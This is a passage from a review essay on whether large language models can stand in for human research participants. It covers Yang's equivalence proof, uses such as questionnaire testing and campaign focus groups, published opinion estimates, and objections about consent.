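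Generalisation is the most important of the five problems for replacing people, because validate-then-simulate assumes it. Anthis and colleagues call it one of the more fundamental challenges. They currently recommend simulation only for exploratory work such as pilot studies, so they and Hullman's team largely agree about current practice.

Anthis et al. and Hullman et al. disagree about how much could change if models improved. Anthis et al. want researchers to register simulated predictions before collecting human data, and would rely more on simulation in fields where those predictions succeed. Hullman et al. argue that past success does not guarantee future success. A long record of predictions on new questions would still show how often a model is wrong and by how much. Whether that accuracy is good enough depends on the consequences of an error.

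### A proof of equivalence

Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, offers a proof that a well-calibrated model can match human data. The proof covers only the prediction of averages, judged by squared error. Under ten assumptions, as the training data grow, the model's expected squared error approaches

Σ pₖvₖ + Σ pₖbₖ²,

summed over the conditions k of an experiment. Here pₖ is the share of cases in each condition, vₖ is the variance of people's answers, and bₖ is the bias that remains after unlimited training. No predictor can avoid the first sum. If every bₖ is zero, the model does as well as someone who knows the true human averages.

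The proof therefore does not establish how large the biases are. Its strongest assumptions are that the training data are a random sample of the population of interest and include every condition of the experiment. For the snow shovel question, the training data would have to contain a representative sample of people's ratings of that price rise, which means someone would already have done the survey. Yang acknowledges that web text is not a representative sample, and excludes new kinds of intervention and safety-critical decisions.

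The paper also says that the method still needs human data. Its protocol requires at least 500 pairs of human and model answers to estimate the bias, 100 people to check that the prompts convey the intended conditions, and a final comparison of the human and simulated effects. In one worked example, a survey experiment on attitudes to immigration would need 100 people in each of two groups. The protocol uses 500 human answers for calibration and the original 200 for the final comparison, 700 in total, although the 200 would have been enough to answer the question without the model.

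Even 700 would not be enough. The final comparison has to show that the human and simulated effects differ by less than 0.02. The paper reports that the example passes, but its own formula gives a standard error of about 0.039 for the difference, so the test would fail even if the two estimates were identical. Passing would require at least 540 people per group, no matter how many answers the model supplied.

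Calibration could recover its cost if one set of human answers were reused in many later studies. But those studies would have to be comparable to the one that supplied the answers, and checking this for a new study requires new human answers.

### Uses ranked by the cost of an error

No check can rule out bias in advance, so whether a model may replace people depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether anyone would notice the error.

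#### Testing a questionnaire

Errors do the least harm when a model is used to test a draft questionnaire. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gives the draft to 50 simulated participants and examines the reasoning they write before each answer. One draft asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content in the past 30 days. Simulated participants who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise it, while those who knew more answered "often". The question was therefore measuring both exposure to AI-generated content and the ability to recognise it. The revised version asks about content that people *believed* was AI-generated.

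The simulated answers don't have to be accurate for this purpose, because an ambiguous question is faulty however the ambiguity is found. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of the researcher's time. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful, and its criticisms often matched problems they had found only through human pilots or interviews. It would be a serious mistake, though, to skip the human pilot because the simulation found nothing wrong.

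#### Choosing among interventions

A company that has fifty ideas but can test only five can use a model to draw up the shortlist. The human experiment will expose any bad idea on the list, but nobody will find out if the model rejected the best one. Adding a few randomly chosen rejects to the experiment would show how often this happens. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish how they used simulations along with the final human results, which would show how far such shortlists can be trusted.

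A company loses this protection if it introduces the top-ranked idea without first testing it with people. Spotify warns that if predictions understate effects, a company could undervalue its improvements across many products.

#### Reaching rare groups

Proponents also suggest simulating people who are hard to recruit, such as members of small minorities, or people from the past, because human data on them are scarce. For the same reason, researchers can't tell whether the simulation is right. Models also tend to do worse on uncommon groups, so a good result for the general population is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for these groups. If a health service plans a clinic around simulated patients, any error would harm the group, which may have no other data to dispute the plan. The service can use a simulation to prepare questions for the few patients it can reach, but should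 not use it in place of their answers.

#### Campaign focus groups

In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) judge a political party's use of simulated focus groups by its purpose, the risk of acting on a wrong result, and how firmly real voter data support the simulation. They reject simulation at any level of risk when the purpose is to observe how people form political views through discussion. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned characters and suppress minority views.

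They allow weakly grounded simulations for comparing campaign messages only in low-stakes internal work. As the risk rises, the simulation needs better data, and at the highest stakes the party has to test the message with real voters before using it. In the podcast *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli says a party may use a simulated group for internal brainstorming but should never rely on one to decide whether to enter an alliance.

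Because simulations are cheap, a faction within a party can also easily keep running them until one supports its position. Novelli and colleagues call this "results shopping". It is a deliberate form of the analytic flexibility that Cummins measured.

The polling company Ipsos tried AI personas during the 2024 British election campaign. According to Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, four out of five personas changed their preferred party after reading statements by local candidates. A campaign that relied on this result might spend heavily on such statements without evidence that real voters are so easily persuaded. Ipsos says that its personas can't fully replicate human decisions and are likely to be most useful in early creative work.

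#### Published estimates of opinion

A published figure reaches people who can't check it and may act on it as a fact about the public. Futurism reports that the data journalist G. Elliott Morris found errors of at least several percentage points in simulated samples, too large for academic, political and most commercial research. Morris would not trust the samples at all for subgroups. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* also defends human data, though NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs its own survey panel.

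Wrong figures could also influence the opinions they are meant to measure. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries in Karpas's podcast that leaders will learn about the public from AI and then present this artificial picture to voters. An estimate based only on simulated answers should therefore not be presented as a measurement of public opinion. A rectified estimate can be, because it uses a random sample of people, but its stated sample size should count only the people who answered.

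### Consent and the right to be heard

Some objections would remain even if simulations were perfectly accurate. William Agnew and colleagues (2024) conclude that proposals to replace participants "ignore and ultimately conflict with foundational values of work with human participants".

Simulated participants cannot meaningfully refuse to take part, object to a question or withdraw, as people can, because nobody is there to give or withhold consent. They also cannot speak for a group. When a city asks disabled residents about a new bus station, the residents can reject all the options, bargain for another and later hold the city to its promises. Predicting their answers, even perfectly, would not give them this influence. This objection to replacing people is much weaker for shampoo ratings, since few people would claim a right to be consulted about them.

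Digital twins also raise a problem of consent because they imitate real individuals. Someone who agrees to a two-hour interview has not necessarily agreed to let a model answer every later question for them.

The main reply is that simulation can spare people burdens and harm. Simulated participants don't get tired, so researchers could give them questionnaires too long for most people. Some researchers propose simulating experiments that would be unethical with real participants, such as new versions of the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Persson and colleagues mention that simulation also lets a company avoid exposing its users to inferior versions of a product.

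This reply is convincing when simulation improves or shortens a study that people will still take part in, because fewer of them waste time on bad questions. It is weaker for experiments too harmful to run, because there will never be human results to check the simulated ones against. If a prison adopted a policy based on such a simulation and the prediction was wrong, the harm would fall on prisoners who had never agreed to an experiment. Anthis and colleagues address whether accurate simulations are possible and leave open whether anyone should build them.
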